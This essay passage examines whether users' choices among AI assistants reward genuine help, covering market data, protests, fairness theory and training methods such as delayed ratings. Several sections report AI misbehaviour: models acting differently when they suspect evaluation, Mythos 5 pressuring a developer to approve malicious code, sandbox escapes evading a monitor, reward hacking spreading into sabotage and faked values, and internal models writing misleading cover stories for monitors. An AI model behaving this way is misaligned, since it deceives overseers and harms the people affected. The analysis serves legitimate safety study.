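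Users might do better to rely on someone else's checks. Zainab Alalawi and colleagues modelled this in 2024 using evolutionary game theory, in which strategies that do well spread through a population. In their model, users decide whether to trust AI systems, developers decide whether to build them safely, and regulators decide whether to enforce the rules. If regulators gain nothing by enforcing the rules, trustworthy AI does not become established. Governments can improve this outcome by rewarding regulators who enforce the rules, provided the systems are not too risky for users.

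Users can also make their trust depend on how effective regulators are. In the model, this leads to effective regulation and safer AI if enforcement is not too expensive. It is a form of partner choice in which users judge the regulator instead of the assistant. That may be easier than judging every answer, but users still need to know whether the regulator is effective.

### How people divide their use

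Users can choose among several large providers. Nolan (2026) reports that, by Sensor Tower's estimates, ChatGPT had 46.4% of the market for AI assistants at the end of May 2026, Google's Gemini had 27.7% and Anthropic's Claude had about 10.3%. According to Sensor Tower's own announcement, ChatGPT's share first fell below 50% in March.

An assistant's share can fall even if none of its users leave. The American Bazaar reports over 1.1 billion monthly users for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude. Dividing each number by that assistant's share gives about 2.4 billion, so the shares seem to be based on the sum of the assistants' separate audiences. Someone who uses two assistants would then count twice. Suppose 100 people use only ChatGPT and 60 use only Gemini, which gives ChatGPT 62.5%. If 40 of the ChatGPT users start using Gemini as well, ChatGPT's share drops to 50%,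 although it still has 100 users.

Many of Claude's users also use other assistants. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) finds that 58.3% of Claude's users in January 2026 also used ChatGPT, and that this share was rising. Only 1.4% of ChatGPT's users also used Claude in January, rising to 3.7% in May. Apptopia concludes that Claude was not taking mobile users away from ChatGPT, even though Claude's daily mobile users in the United States had grown by 1,100% since the start of the year and ChatGPT's had fallen by 12%.

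According to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* (2026), people spend about 215 minutes a month on ChatGPT, 120 on Claude and 100 on Gemini. Combined with the monthly user numbers, these figures would give ChatGPT roughly 71% of the time people spend on the three, compared with 55% of their combined audience. The estimate is rough because the two sets of figures may not cover the same users, but it suggests that ChatGPT remains the main assistant for many people who also try others. Time is a poor measure of benefit, since a good answer may end a conversation sooner.

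Someone who uses two assistants can compare them without giving either up. This makes her more like the user in Collina and colleagues' game, as long as she sometimes asks both the same question. If she uses one for work and the other for personal advice, she learns little about which is better at either task.

An assistant's memory of a user can make it harder for her to switch to a competitor. Suppose a competitor's assistant would save her ten minutes a week, but she would need five hours to explain her projects and preferences to it. She would recover that time only after 30 weeks, and by then her old provider may have caught up. Rules that let her take her history with her would make switching faster. Memory also has a benefit for users who stay, because an assistant that remembers them may serve them better.

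Bundling makes one assistant easier to start using than the others. Google builds Gemini into Android phones and its office software, and Microsoft includes Copilot in Windows. People may use these assistants because they are already there. But convenience doesn't guarantee that people will keep using them. Apptopia found that daily US use of Microsoft's consumer Copilot app fell by 60% in the first months of 2026, the largest drop in its comparison.

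### Two protests

Users sometimes react strongly enough to show what they care about. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and removed the older model from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested, and some described the change as losing a friend. Within about a day, Sam Altman promised to let paying subscribers use GPT-4o again.

These users were asking for a model that had validated them more and been less careful with delusional thinking. They may also have missed its writing style or the routines they had built around it. The protest was intense but seems to have come from a small part of the user base. OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users in February 2026, so the 0.1% who still chose GPT-4o each day would be roughly 900,000 people. This figure somewhat understates demand because most users had no access to the model. In blind tests, Conlon and Schwardmann's participants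 preferred the newer GPT-5.2.

OpenAI gave in to complaints before many people could have left, so complaints alone can change what a provider offers. Complaints also give the most weight to the users who care most. A provider that responds to them may keep a product that most of its users don't want and that is risky for some who do.

The other protest was about a provider's conduct. Some users called for a boycott after OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon in February 2026. According to AI Toolbox's *ChatGPT vs. Gemini vs. Claude* (2026), uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295%, negative reviews rose by 775%, and 1.5 million people pledged support for a campaign called QuitGPT. The blog is a weak source. It gives xAI's Grok 15.2% of the market, which would leave only 0.4% for all assistants outside the top four, whereas The American Bazaar puts Grok below 5%.

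Even if the numbers are right, a large percentage increase can involve few people. If one user in a thousand deletes the app on a normal day, a 295% increase raises that to about four in a thousand. ChatGPT's app still reached a billion monthly users in May. Its share fell below 50% in the month after the deal, but Gemini had been gaining for more than a year, and people who added a second assistant would also have lowered the share. The timing is consistent with a boycott, but it isn't enough to tell how much the boycott contributed.

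The people who left ChatGPT in the boycott were punishing its provider for how it might affect others, since the deal had not made the chatbot's answers any worse for them. In most of the biological examples, choosers respond only to how a partner treats them, or is likely to treat them. Human choosers can also care about third parties, and Dhaliwal and colleagues' experiments suggest that they may gain a good reputation by showing it. That gives providers some reason to behave well towards people who aren't their customers, but only when bad conduct is public and enough users object to it. Users may also pledge to leave and then stay, since pledging is much easier than leaving.

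### Buyers who can measure results

Companies that buy AI for their staff come closest to the user in Collina and colleagues' theorem. The researchers mention an employer that tests several assistants and then signs a contract with one. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Coasean Singularity?* that people want AI agents for the results they produce, not for their own sake. A company can often measure those results, for instance by counting how many customer queries an assistant resolves.

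Suppose a company tries two assistants on 400 queries each, and one resolves 70% and the other 62%. Two equally good assistants would show a gap this large less than one time in 50. If these are the assistants' true success rates and a single user tries each on ten questions, the worse assistant will do at least as well as the better one more than four times in ten. So the company can find a difference that the user would probably miss, even if she judged every answer correctly. The company can also assign tasks at random, as METR did, instead of asking employees whether they feel faster.

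Business buyers seem to choose differently from consumers. Apptopia puts Claude's share of the US consumer mobile market at about 17% and says its share among businesses is much larger. That fits the idea that buyers who measure results reward different qualities, but it doesn't show that they choose better. Prices, security requirements, existing contracts and the kinds of work businesses do could all explain the difference.

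Large buyers can also measure the wrong thing. Shahidi and colleagues expect buyers to rely on benchmarks but also on word of mouth, partly because buyers will worry that providers train for the benchmarks. They also expect people to use AI agents to interview and test other agents. This would make comparison easier, but a testing agent may overlook faults in the agents it tests if it shares their biases.

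Even a careful company chooses an assistant for its own benefit. If it judges a customer-service assistant by how quickly complaints end, it may select one that persuades customers to give up refunds they are owed. Those customers did not choose the assistant, and they can avoid it only by taking their business elsewhere.

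## Would an assistant shaped by users' choices stay fair once users could not leave?

When a customer can't replace the AI assistant that handles her refund, how it treats her depends partly on what kind of assistant users' choices have produced. If those choices have produced concern for users, meaning a stable tendency to act for a user's benefit even when her reaction makes no difference, the assistant might still treat her well. If they have produced assistants that behave well only when bad conduct would lose customers, she has little protection.

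Baumard and colleagues think partner choice gave humans this kind of concern, because the safest way to get a good reputation is to deserve it. They assume that people can't be sure when others will discover their cheating, that others can read their motives to some extent, and that cheaters who are caught lose many future partners. Some of these assumptions fit AI models better than others.

### Knowing when someone is watching

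The sensible knave misjudges the risk of discovery, but a model that could always tell when people were checking its behaviour never would. Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. The model considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of the test episodes, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a task. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning once they knew a monitor was watching.

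A high rate of suspicion during tests doesn't show that a model can tell tests from ordinary use. Suppose a model behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested, which happens in 96% of tests. If it also suspects this in 90% of real conversations, users will see good behavior almost as often as testers do. If it does so in only 5% of them, users will rarely see good behavior. AISI's figure covers only tests. A model can also consider that it might be in a test without believing that it is.

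It is harder to find out whether suspicion of a test changes what a model does. In its own audits, Anthropic used tools to read Mythos 5.2's internal states. A judge model labelled 43% of the transcripts as containing a concrete choice shaped by awareness of a test, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post by the LessWrong user cheema (2026), gives these figures and criticizes Anthropic for reporting neither the direction nor the size of the effect. An assistant that behaves better because it suspects a test is much more worrying than one that only mentions its suspicion in an answer.

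A 2025 experiment with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini found that the models behaved better when they were aware of being tested. The researchers edited the models' written reasoning to remove or add this awareness, then counted covert actions, in which a model secretly breaks a rule. *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights, September '25* reports that removing awareness raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and adding it lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. So some of the good conduct depended on awareness of a test, but the models still avoided covert actions about three quarters of the time without it.

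Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

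Mythos 5 was therefore a poor judge of when its actions had real consequences. Baumard and colleagues' argument relies on such errors, because they make calculated cheating a bad strategy. But an error favours honesty only if somebody discovers it and the model, or its successor, changes as a result. AISI discovered this one, and newer models behaved better in its tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason, which could be better training or greater awareness of being tested.

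### Reading motives from text

People can judge each other's motives because guilt, hesitation and affection are hard to fake for long, and because old friends have seen each other tired, angry and tempted. An assistant can write a sympathetic sentence as easily as any other, and preference training may reward it for doing so. After months of use, a user knows how the assistant writes and, where she could check the results, how well it works. She has much less evidence of what it would do if her interests conflicted with what its training rewarded.

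Asking the assistant about its values doesn't help much, given how far Mythos 5's answers differed from its actions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argues in *Claude Mythos* that a capable model has every incentive to look well-intentioned, so good behaviour in a developer's safety report is weak evidence of how deep its good intentions are.

Unlike users, developers can inspect a model's internal states as well as its words, so they are better placed to act as Heintz and colleagues' vigilant partners. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening.

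One of those properties is that models have to write down their reasoning on hard problems. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without showing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. AISI also asked models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

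The 45% figure leaves out the 64% of test episodes in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, and AISI had switched off the model's safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. Still, users seldom look for misbehaviour, and even a specialist institute that was looking for it missed a good deal.

If developers rather than users detect bad motives, then developers also select against them. Competition for users may encourage a developer to check, because a scandal loses customers. But the developer decides what to check for and how much bad behaviour to accept.

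### One model, millions of conversations

In one respect, AI models have more reason to be honest than people do. A human adviser who would mislead a client in one conversation in a million will probably never do it, because at 2,000 conversations a year the first case would take 500 years on average. An assistant with the same tendency and 100 million conversations a day misleads about 100 users daily. If one in a thousand of them recognises what happened and publishes it, the first report should appear within about ten days.

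Anyone who reads the report can give the assistant the same prompt and see whether it responds the same way. People can't recreate the conditions of a friend's lapse to check whether it was an accident. ChatGPT's praise for the soggy cereal cafe spread quickly because other users could try bad ideas of their own.

By the same calculation, the first report would take about 27 years if only one misled user in a million noticed the lapse and published it. An assistant can therefore be under strong pressure to avoid obvious lapses but almost none to avoid subtle ones, such as leaving out a counterargument. Repetition also helps less if the assistant misleads only certain users, as some models trained on simulated users did, because other people who try the prompt may get an honest answer.

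Even a developer with full records can miss serious lapses. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. The search missed some relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts from its tests and training. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them. Claude reviewed those and found the same four cases, but no others as serious.

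A developer can find four cases of breaking into computer systems among hundreds of millions of records, which no group of users could do. But the search worked because break-ins leave traces such as web addresses. Slanted advice leaves no comparable trace, and a search for it would need a standard of what good advice would have been.

When users leave because an assistant's misconduct was exposed, the provider bears the loss, so the loss can affect the assistant only through training. Whether the assistant would stay fair once users could not leave depends largely on whether that training teaches it to avoid all misconduct or only the kind people notice.

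### What rewarding appearances can teach

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues describe an experiment at Anthropic on whether a model that learns to fake success in one kind of task also becomes worse in other ways. They gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's training programme where such cheating was possible. One trick was to make a program exit early with a success signal, so that the task appeared complete even though the code didn't work.

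The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also did worse on tests unrelated to those tasks. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with people who had bad intentions and pretended to share its developers' values. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

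They then applied ordinary preference training with chat-like prompts. Afterwards, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent on longer tasks. This is close to what the sensible knave aims for, which is to behave well where people have been judging and badly elsewhere. The model need not have planned it, because training had changed its behaviour only in chat-like situations.

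When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks, it still cheated, but its misconduct did not spread to other behaviour. What a model learns from a reward therefore seems to depend on how the rewarded act fits with everything else it has learned about good and bad behaviour. More varied preference training also helped limit the spread.

The experiment shows that rewarding a model for falsely appearing to succeed can change more than the behaviour that was rewarded. It is only indirect evidence about users' approval, because automated checks determined the rewards and the researchers chose tasks they knew a model could cheat on. Flattery is also a milder fault than faking a result.

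The same tendency to generalise could also work in users' favour. Baumard and colleagues give a similar explanation of how humans differ from other animals. If a species cooperates only to hunt one kind of prey, choosers need partners who hunt and share well, and selection can produce that behaviour without a general sense of fairness. Humans cooperate in so many ways that choosers look for someone who will be fair in situations neither has faced yet.

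People use assistants for a very wide range of tasks, so assistants are more like human partners than like cleaner fish. If users rewarded honest help across all these tasks, a general disposition to help honestly might be the simplest thing for a model to learn. But if users reward accuracy in programming and reassurance in personal matters, the disposition that fits best is to give people what they respond to. Users' choices could produce either of these general dispositions, but only the first would be concern for users.

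### When the other shop closes

The fairness models predict that users who can't leave won't get a fair share. Choice got users good terms only by making providers compete, and without that competition a provider that cares only about profit has to offer just enough to make the assistant worth using.

Baumard and colleagues answer the charge that their theory reduces fairness to bargaining power. They accept that a storekeeper could charge more for snow shovels after a storm, but point out that good partners don't use every advantage immediately. After a dry winter, the customers will have the advantage. Both sides do better over the years if each can rely on the other not to exploit such moments, so a storekeeper who wants to keep his reputation will charge much the same price whatever the weather.

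Suppose a shopkeeper could make an extra $500 by raising a price during a storm, but would then lose $50 a month in profit from offended customers. He would lose overall if they stayed away for more than ten months. This explains well why he might not raise the price, as long as customers have another shop to go to. If his became the only shop they could ever use, he would no longer face that monthly loss and would have no such reason for restraint. The argument therefore applies much better to temporary dependence, such as a week when a competitor's assistant is out of service, than to permanent dependence.

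Once users cannot leave, fair treatment depends on whether the assistant has dispositions that last without the incentive to keep them. History and experiments both provide some evidence about whether such dispositions last in humans.

### The long history of unequal societies

The philosopher Francesco Guala thinks history is evidence against a stable sense of fairness. *Bargaining power and the evolution of un-fair, non-mutualistic moral norms* (Guala, 2013), his commentary on Baumard and colleagues' article, describes a U-shaped curve in equality over time. Mobile foragers were highly egalitarian, and modern democracies at least aim at equal rights. Most accounts of evolved fairness leave out the roughly ten thousand years of castes, slavery and absolute rulers in between.

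Guala explains this by people's lack of outside options. Early states arose on fertile land surrounded by dry land, so people who disliked their terms had nowhere to go. Farmers had stored food to defend, which favoured a class of warriors who could also keep order among the farmers. What a person could demand then depended more on force, wealth and allies than on effort and talent. Moral rules changed along with bargaining power, and myths and religions presented the new inequality as right. Guala concludes that humans evolved a general capacity to make and follow norms, and that the content of those norms depends largely on who has power.

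Baumard and colleagues reply that people in unequal societies still care about fairness but seldom apply it to the social order as a whole. They take the order for granted and judge how individuals behave within it, so they may consider one slave owner fairer than another. Baumard and colleagues cite research in India, where the higher-ranking person in a relationship had specific duties to protect and provide for the lower-ranking one. They add that women, the poor and the young sometimes do revolt in traditional societies, and that revolutionaries have questioned whole institutions in the name of fairness.

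André and Baumard are more inclined to explain the rules of hierarchies by fairness, while Sperber is more inclined to think that many of these rules come from a separate sense of rank. All three object that the general capacity for norms Guala proposes doesn't explain why people come to regard some norms as moral.

Their reply makes it plausible that a sense of fairness survived the loss of outside options. But they concede that it did not give people at the bottom a fair share, which is what matters most to someone who can't leave. Users of an assistant they could not replace might be in a similar position. The provider could raise the price every year or steer users towards its partners' products, and people who looked only at single conversations would find little to object to, because each answer could still be polite, accurate and even-handed.

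People may even judge those without alternatives more harshly. In *Bargaining power, outside options, and moral judgment*, Le Pargneux and Cushman (2024) ran three experiments in which 1,616 participants read about everyday situations where one of two people could do something unpleasant that would benefit both. Suppose two flatmates have a blocked shower, and one can easily wash at a gym. Either could ask the other to clear the drain, or refuse to do it. In situations like this, participants considered the same request or refusal less appropriate when it came from the person with the worse alternative.

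This result supports Guala and weakens DeScioli's objection that people's idea of fairness ignores bargaining power. But it only partly fits the bargaining models, in which a bigger gap between outside options leads to a more unequal deal. Participants' judgements depended only on who had the better option, not on how much better it was.

The experiments did not involve AI, but they suggest one way an assistant could become less fair to dependent users without anyone intending it. If raters think a person with few alternatives should ask for less, a model trained on their ratings may learn to advise such people to accept worse terms.

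### Giving when nothing depends on it

The evidence that people stay fair when they no longer have an incentive to comes mainly from the dictator game. One player receives some money and decides how much, if any, to give to a second player, who can't refuse, retaliate or find another partner. In the usual version, neither learns who the other is. More than 60% of people typically give something, and the average gift is about 20% of the money, whereas the fairness models predict that a player who cares only about money will give nothing.

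If partner choice produced a preference for fairness that people hold for its own sake, we should expect such gifts, because the preference would persist even when the current partner is helpless. But the gifts are well below half, so the second player's lack of power may still reduce his share.

However, the economist John List (2007) found in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* that far fewer players gave anything when they could also take money from the other person. Some of the usual giving in the dictator game may therefore happen because players sense that the experiment is about giving. Baumard and colleagues themselves remark that such games are so artificial that participants have to guess what kind of interaction they are in. Still, many people give money away when keeping it would bring no penalty.

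Such giving supports some hope for assistants, but whether they stay fair would depend on the disposition that users' choices had produced, since that is what outlasts the incentive. In humans, this disposition included some real concern for others, but an assistant whose users mostly rewarded agreement might instead have a habit of agreeing, which would persist just as strongly after users could no longer leave.

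The other difference is that a provider can change its assistant's dispositions when they become inconvenient, whereas nobody can do that to human nature. A disposition that evolved over many generations will not vanish in the few years after a town loses its second shop. A provider can retrain its assistant in days, as Meta did when it increased the weight on predicted hearts. Even an assistant with real concern for its users would protect them only as long as its provider chose to preserve that concern.

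### Would a powerful AI keep some kindness?

A similar dispute concerns AI systems far more capable than people, which might one day no longer depend on human approval. Humans would then be partners without an outside option, and the system could decide how to treat them. Nate Soares leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. His post *Niceness is unnatural* (2022) opens by describing a hope much like the partner-choice account, that an AI may become kind if it grows up among other agents and training rewards it for treating them well.

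Soares gives four reasons for doubt. Kindness helped our ancestors form alliances, but a mind could form them in other ways, for instance by calculating when cooperation is beneficial. Many details of human kindness also depended on our ancestors' environment, and a mind that developed different ones might not be kind in any sense we would recognise. Empathy may depend on peculiarities of the human brain, such as using the same circuits to understand others and ourselves. And an AI that examined its own goals might notice what purpose its kindness had served and replace it with a more efficient tool.

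One commenter on *Niceness is unnatural* agrees that rerunning evolution and hoping for kindness would be a doomed plan, but says nobody needs to do that. The causes of kindness are now present in human minds, where researchers can study them, however they got there. The commenter also doubts that reflection would necessarily destroy kindness, because an AI that already valued altruism, and approved of valuing it, would try to avoid changes that removed it. The difficulty is establishing that value firmly enough before the AI starts revising itself.

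Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares extended the pessimistic argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that training rewards behaviour but leaves behind preferences its designers did not intend, much as evolution gave humans a taste for sweetness that artificial sweeteners can satisfy without providing energy. They think a superhuman AI would probably have strange preferences, and that keeping people free and happy would be unlikely to satisfy them. They also expect that such an AI would not need to trade with humans, because it could get whatever they offer more efficiently elsewhere. In the fairness models' terms, its outside option would be better than any deal with humans.

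The dictator game and the sweetener both show a preference outliving the conditions that produced it. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares points out that people regularly give up genetic success for other things they value. He argues that if an AI cared about goodness only in the way people care about spreading their genes, the future would not be particularly good. People who give money to strangers in an experiment also depart from what selection favoured, but most of us are glad they do. Such departures can be kind or harmful, and the argument from evolution alone can't show which is more likely for AI.

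A commenter on *The curious case of pretty good human inner/outer alignment* attributes much of human niceness to the fact that relatives and neighbours tended to share genes, so cooperative individuals often met others like themselves. They also met the same individuals repeatedly. A powerful AI, however, would have little reason to treat its choices as linked to ours, which favours the pessimists. It might have more reason to cooperate with copies of itself, but that would not help people.

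Paul Christiano, a researcher who has worked on preference training, gives the best-known optimistic reply. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?* reports that he finds it plausible that AI will be at least somewhat nice to humans, as humans are to animals. A little kindness might be enough, because a civilisation that could use all the Sun's energy would give up very little by sparing the Earth.

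Yudkowsky answered in a 2024 essay that an AI wouldn't leave humans their sunlight just because it would give up very little by doing so. The sunlight that reaches the Earth is about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. The same fraction of a $170 billion fortune is about $77, yet a stranger who asks a billionaire for $77 won't usually get it. This is a good answer to anyone who argues only from how little the AI would give up. But Christiano's argument also assumes that the AI would care slightly about humans, and some billionaires do give money to strangers.

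The comparison with animals supports him less than it first appears to. Animals can't bargain with us or choose other keepers, and how they live depends mostly on what people want from them. Many dogs live well and many farmed chickens live badly, though the same person may own a dog and eat chicken. An assistant's slight concern for humans could likewise be enough for them to survive but not nearly enough for them to be treated fairly.

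How human kindness evolved can't settle the dispute for either side. Soares is right that an incentive to cooperate doesn't guarantee kindness, and the experiment at Anthropic shows that preference training can improve a model's behaviour in chats while it still misbehaves elsewhere. But developers can choose what they reward and inspect the results, which natural selection could not do. How much kindness would remain once users could not leave therefore depends more on how well developers can instil and verify it than on whether users once had a choice.

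### Models that users never choose

Users may never get to choose or reject some of the most capable models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than the ones they sell. More than two dozen people familiar with the discussions told Mills that many employees no longer believe such models can be released safely. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use and whether to train new ones at all. Some of Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for monitors.

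An internal model has no subscribers who can cancel and does not appear in public rankings. Public users' choices may still shape it if its developer trains it on those users' ratings or starts from the weights of a released model. After that, its only users are the developer's staff, who can complain but can't easily take their work to a competitor's model. They may also value speed in research more than the qualities the public would want.

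An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company is also responsible for how it uses models itself. Mills describes one proposal in which companies would keep their best models internal and give outsiders access through products for business, science and mathematics. Customers could choose among those products, but not among the models behind them. People affected by the research a company does or the decisions it makes with such a model could choose neither the product nor the model.

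## What would make users' choices reward real help?

Users' choices reward real help only if users can see whether an assistant helps them, help is hard to fake, reputations spread, and users can easily leave. Providers, outside testers and lawmakers can improve all four conditions, though researchers have tried some of the remedies only in small experiments.

### Rating advice after the result is known

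A rating at the end of a conversation is partly a forecast. Someone who has just picked a television on an assistant's advice doesn't yet know if it will suit her, so she rates the conversation by how well she expects it to. An assistant can raise that expectation by finding her a better television or by exaggerating what a poor one can do. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, proposed asking for the rating after the user has seen the result.

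Liang and colleagues' main experiment simulated a shop. The assistant could see the price and eight features of each of three products. A larger language model played the customer, who had to ask the assistant about the features and then bought one product or none. The customer then learned whether the purchase met its requirement, such as 8K resolution. After that, it compared this conversation with another and picked the better one. The researchers used 10,000 of these comparisons for ordinary preference training, and trained another copy of the assistant on choices the customer made before learning the result.

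The customer's benefit was scored as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that didn't meet the requirement. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $1,000 when an $800 television would have met the requirement scored 0.8. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while benefit fell below zero. In one case, the assistant claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. With delayed ratings, satisfaction and benefit rose together.

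Liang and colleagues then had 200 people each shop with one of two assistants, the first trained on immediate ratings and the second on delayed ratings. Right after the conversation, people rated the two about the same, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. After buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the averages were 2.65 for the first assistant and 3.71 for the second. Average benefit was −0.16 with the first and 0.43 with the second, and the regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% and 23%.

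Simulating the results during training saves time and avoids exposing real people to bad advice. The simulation can favour honesty even if it makes mistakes, as long as the assistant's words don't influence those mistakes. Suppose a customer gives a rating of 3 to an honest assistant that finds nothing suitable, 1 to an assistant whose false claim she discovers, and 5 to one whose false claim seems to come true. If the simulation wrongly confirms one false claim in ten, lying gets an average rating of 1.4. Lying would do better only if the simulation wrongly confirmed more than half of false claims.

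But it's easy to look up whether a television has 8K resolution. Nobody has a comparable table of facts for whether a couple should separate, and a language model that simulates the next five years of their lives may share the assistant's misconceptions. Liang and colleagues accept that complex, multi-stage situations will need a more elaborate method. In the study with real people, those who bought nothing received no further information, so their later ratings couldn't reflect whether the assistant had talked them out of a good purchase.

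### Measuring how users do months later

When nobody can simulate the consequences, a provider can wait and measure them. *Position* (2026) suggests outcomes that may appear only after days or weeks, such as less regret, steady progress towards goals, better relationships and more accurate beliefs. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) also considers long-term costs to users' thinking skills and sense of identity. A provider could randomly assign users to different versions of an assistant, as in an A/B test, but ask them about these outcomes months later instead of counting daily visits.

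Measuring later can change which version of an assistant looks better. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a month-long study of assistants that either sought or avoided a personal relationship with the user. The relationship-seeking version improved people's mood by 2.5 percentage points more, but this effect faded over repeated conversations. Over the month, it did not reduce loneliness, depression or anxiety, or improve general well-being. A provider that measured mood after the first conversation would have chosen the relationship-seeking version.

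Long-run measures are slow, and people drop out. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, for about a year. Of the 1,182 people who answered the first survey, only 439 (37%) answered the second, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. The analysis includes a statistical correction for dropout, but such corrections depend on assumptions about the people who didn't reply. If the users who fared worst were also the least likely to reply, the survey could make a harmful assistant look fairly safe.

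The noise is easier to deal with, at least for a large provider. Ibrahim and colleagues found a difference of 0.19 points on a seven-point scale in satisfaction with social life. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 1.2, a provider would need about 640 final answers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. If only 37% of people replied, it would have to enrol about 1,700 per version, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users. Asking everyone the same question at the start would roughly halve these numbers if the two answers had a correlation of 0.7.

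However, a year-long trial takes a year no matter how many users it enrols, and a provider may replace a model several times in that period. Shorter trials are a compromise. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week randomised trial of Flourish, an app with a well-being chatbot for college students. Providers could also run a long study occasionally to find out which quick signals predict lasting benefit, and use those signals for everyday decisions.

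They would have to keep checking those signals. In Liang and colleagues' study, immediate ratings were significantly correlated with benefit for the assistant trained on delayed ratings, but not for the one trained on immediate ratings. So a signal can be a good guide until a provider starts training on it. This makes slow measures most useful as a regular check on the fast ones, even if they arrive too late to use in deciding on each release.

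### Outside tests and release rules

Independent testers can run checks that few users have the time or knowledge to run. Publishing the results makes it less worthwhile for providers to invest in merely appearing helpful. In the earlier numerical example, where exposure drove away only the deceived user, investing in appearances stopped being the better strategy once the chance of exposure passed 20%. A published test can raise that chance and also warn people who were never deceived.

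Users and buyers can already consult some tests of this kind. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) mentions ImpactBench, which tests how models help or harm well-being, and KORA, which ranks them on child safety. It also cites a counter-terrorism safety test of more than 130 models, three in five of which failed. Companies can require such tests in their contracts, which probably matters more than publishing rankings for consumers, few of whom will read one before opening an app.

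European law now requires some outside checking of ChatGPT. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission placed it under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that ChatGPT's search function must now undergo risk assessments and independent audits, and that OpenAI must provide access to data. But Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, points out that the designation covers the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information, not the part that converses. The audits would therefore probably not cover flattering advice about a quarrel.

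The standard objection to published tests is that providers will train for them. Meta went as far as making a special version of a model for Arena. A tester can reduce this problem by keeping some questions secret and replacing them regularly. If a model handles 95% of the published cases well but only 70% of similar secret ones, the gap is evidence that its provider trained on the test. However, users can't inspect the secret questions, so they have to trust the tester. Secrecy also doesn't help if a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently, so testers need samples of ordinary conversations too, which raises privacy problems.

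Training for a target does less harm when the target is close to real benefit. Liang and colleagues trained assistants only on shopping, but the one trained on delayed ratings also did better on general tests. Its average score for avoiding false statements was 0.50, compared with 0.44 before training and 0.43 after training on immediate ratings. Its sycophancy score, where lower is better, improved only slightly, from 0.685 to 0.667.

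Providers can also let their own expert testers block a release even when users prefer the new version, as OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o rollback. This works best if the provider decides in advance which findings will block a release, because good A/B results make it tempting to explain a warning away. Testers will sometimes be wrong. If 10 of 100 candidate versions are harmful, and testers block 7 of those and 9 of the 90 good ones, more than half of the blocked versions are fine. The rule is still worth having in that case if releasing a harmful version does at least 1.3 times as much damage as holding back a good one.

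Some people will find this paternalistic, since adults are usually free to prefer pleasant company to honest advice. The objection mostly doesn't apply to delayed ratings, because users make the final judgment themselves, and in the shopping study they gave up almost no immediate satisfaction. It applies more to measures of well-being, because researchers choose what to measure. *Position* rightly notes that pain and discomfort can contribute to long-term well-being, but a provider could use this to excuse almost any unpleasant assistant. Measuring progress towards goals that users set would give them more say.

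Some users may still prefer comfort months later, even knowing the harm it has done them. None of these experiments shows that they are mistaken. The case for overruling them is strongest when the harm is severe and the person can't judge it at the time, as in a mental health crisis. For milder flattery, it seems better to let users adjust how warm an assistant is, as long as the setting doesn't change which facts and objections the assistant mentions.

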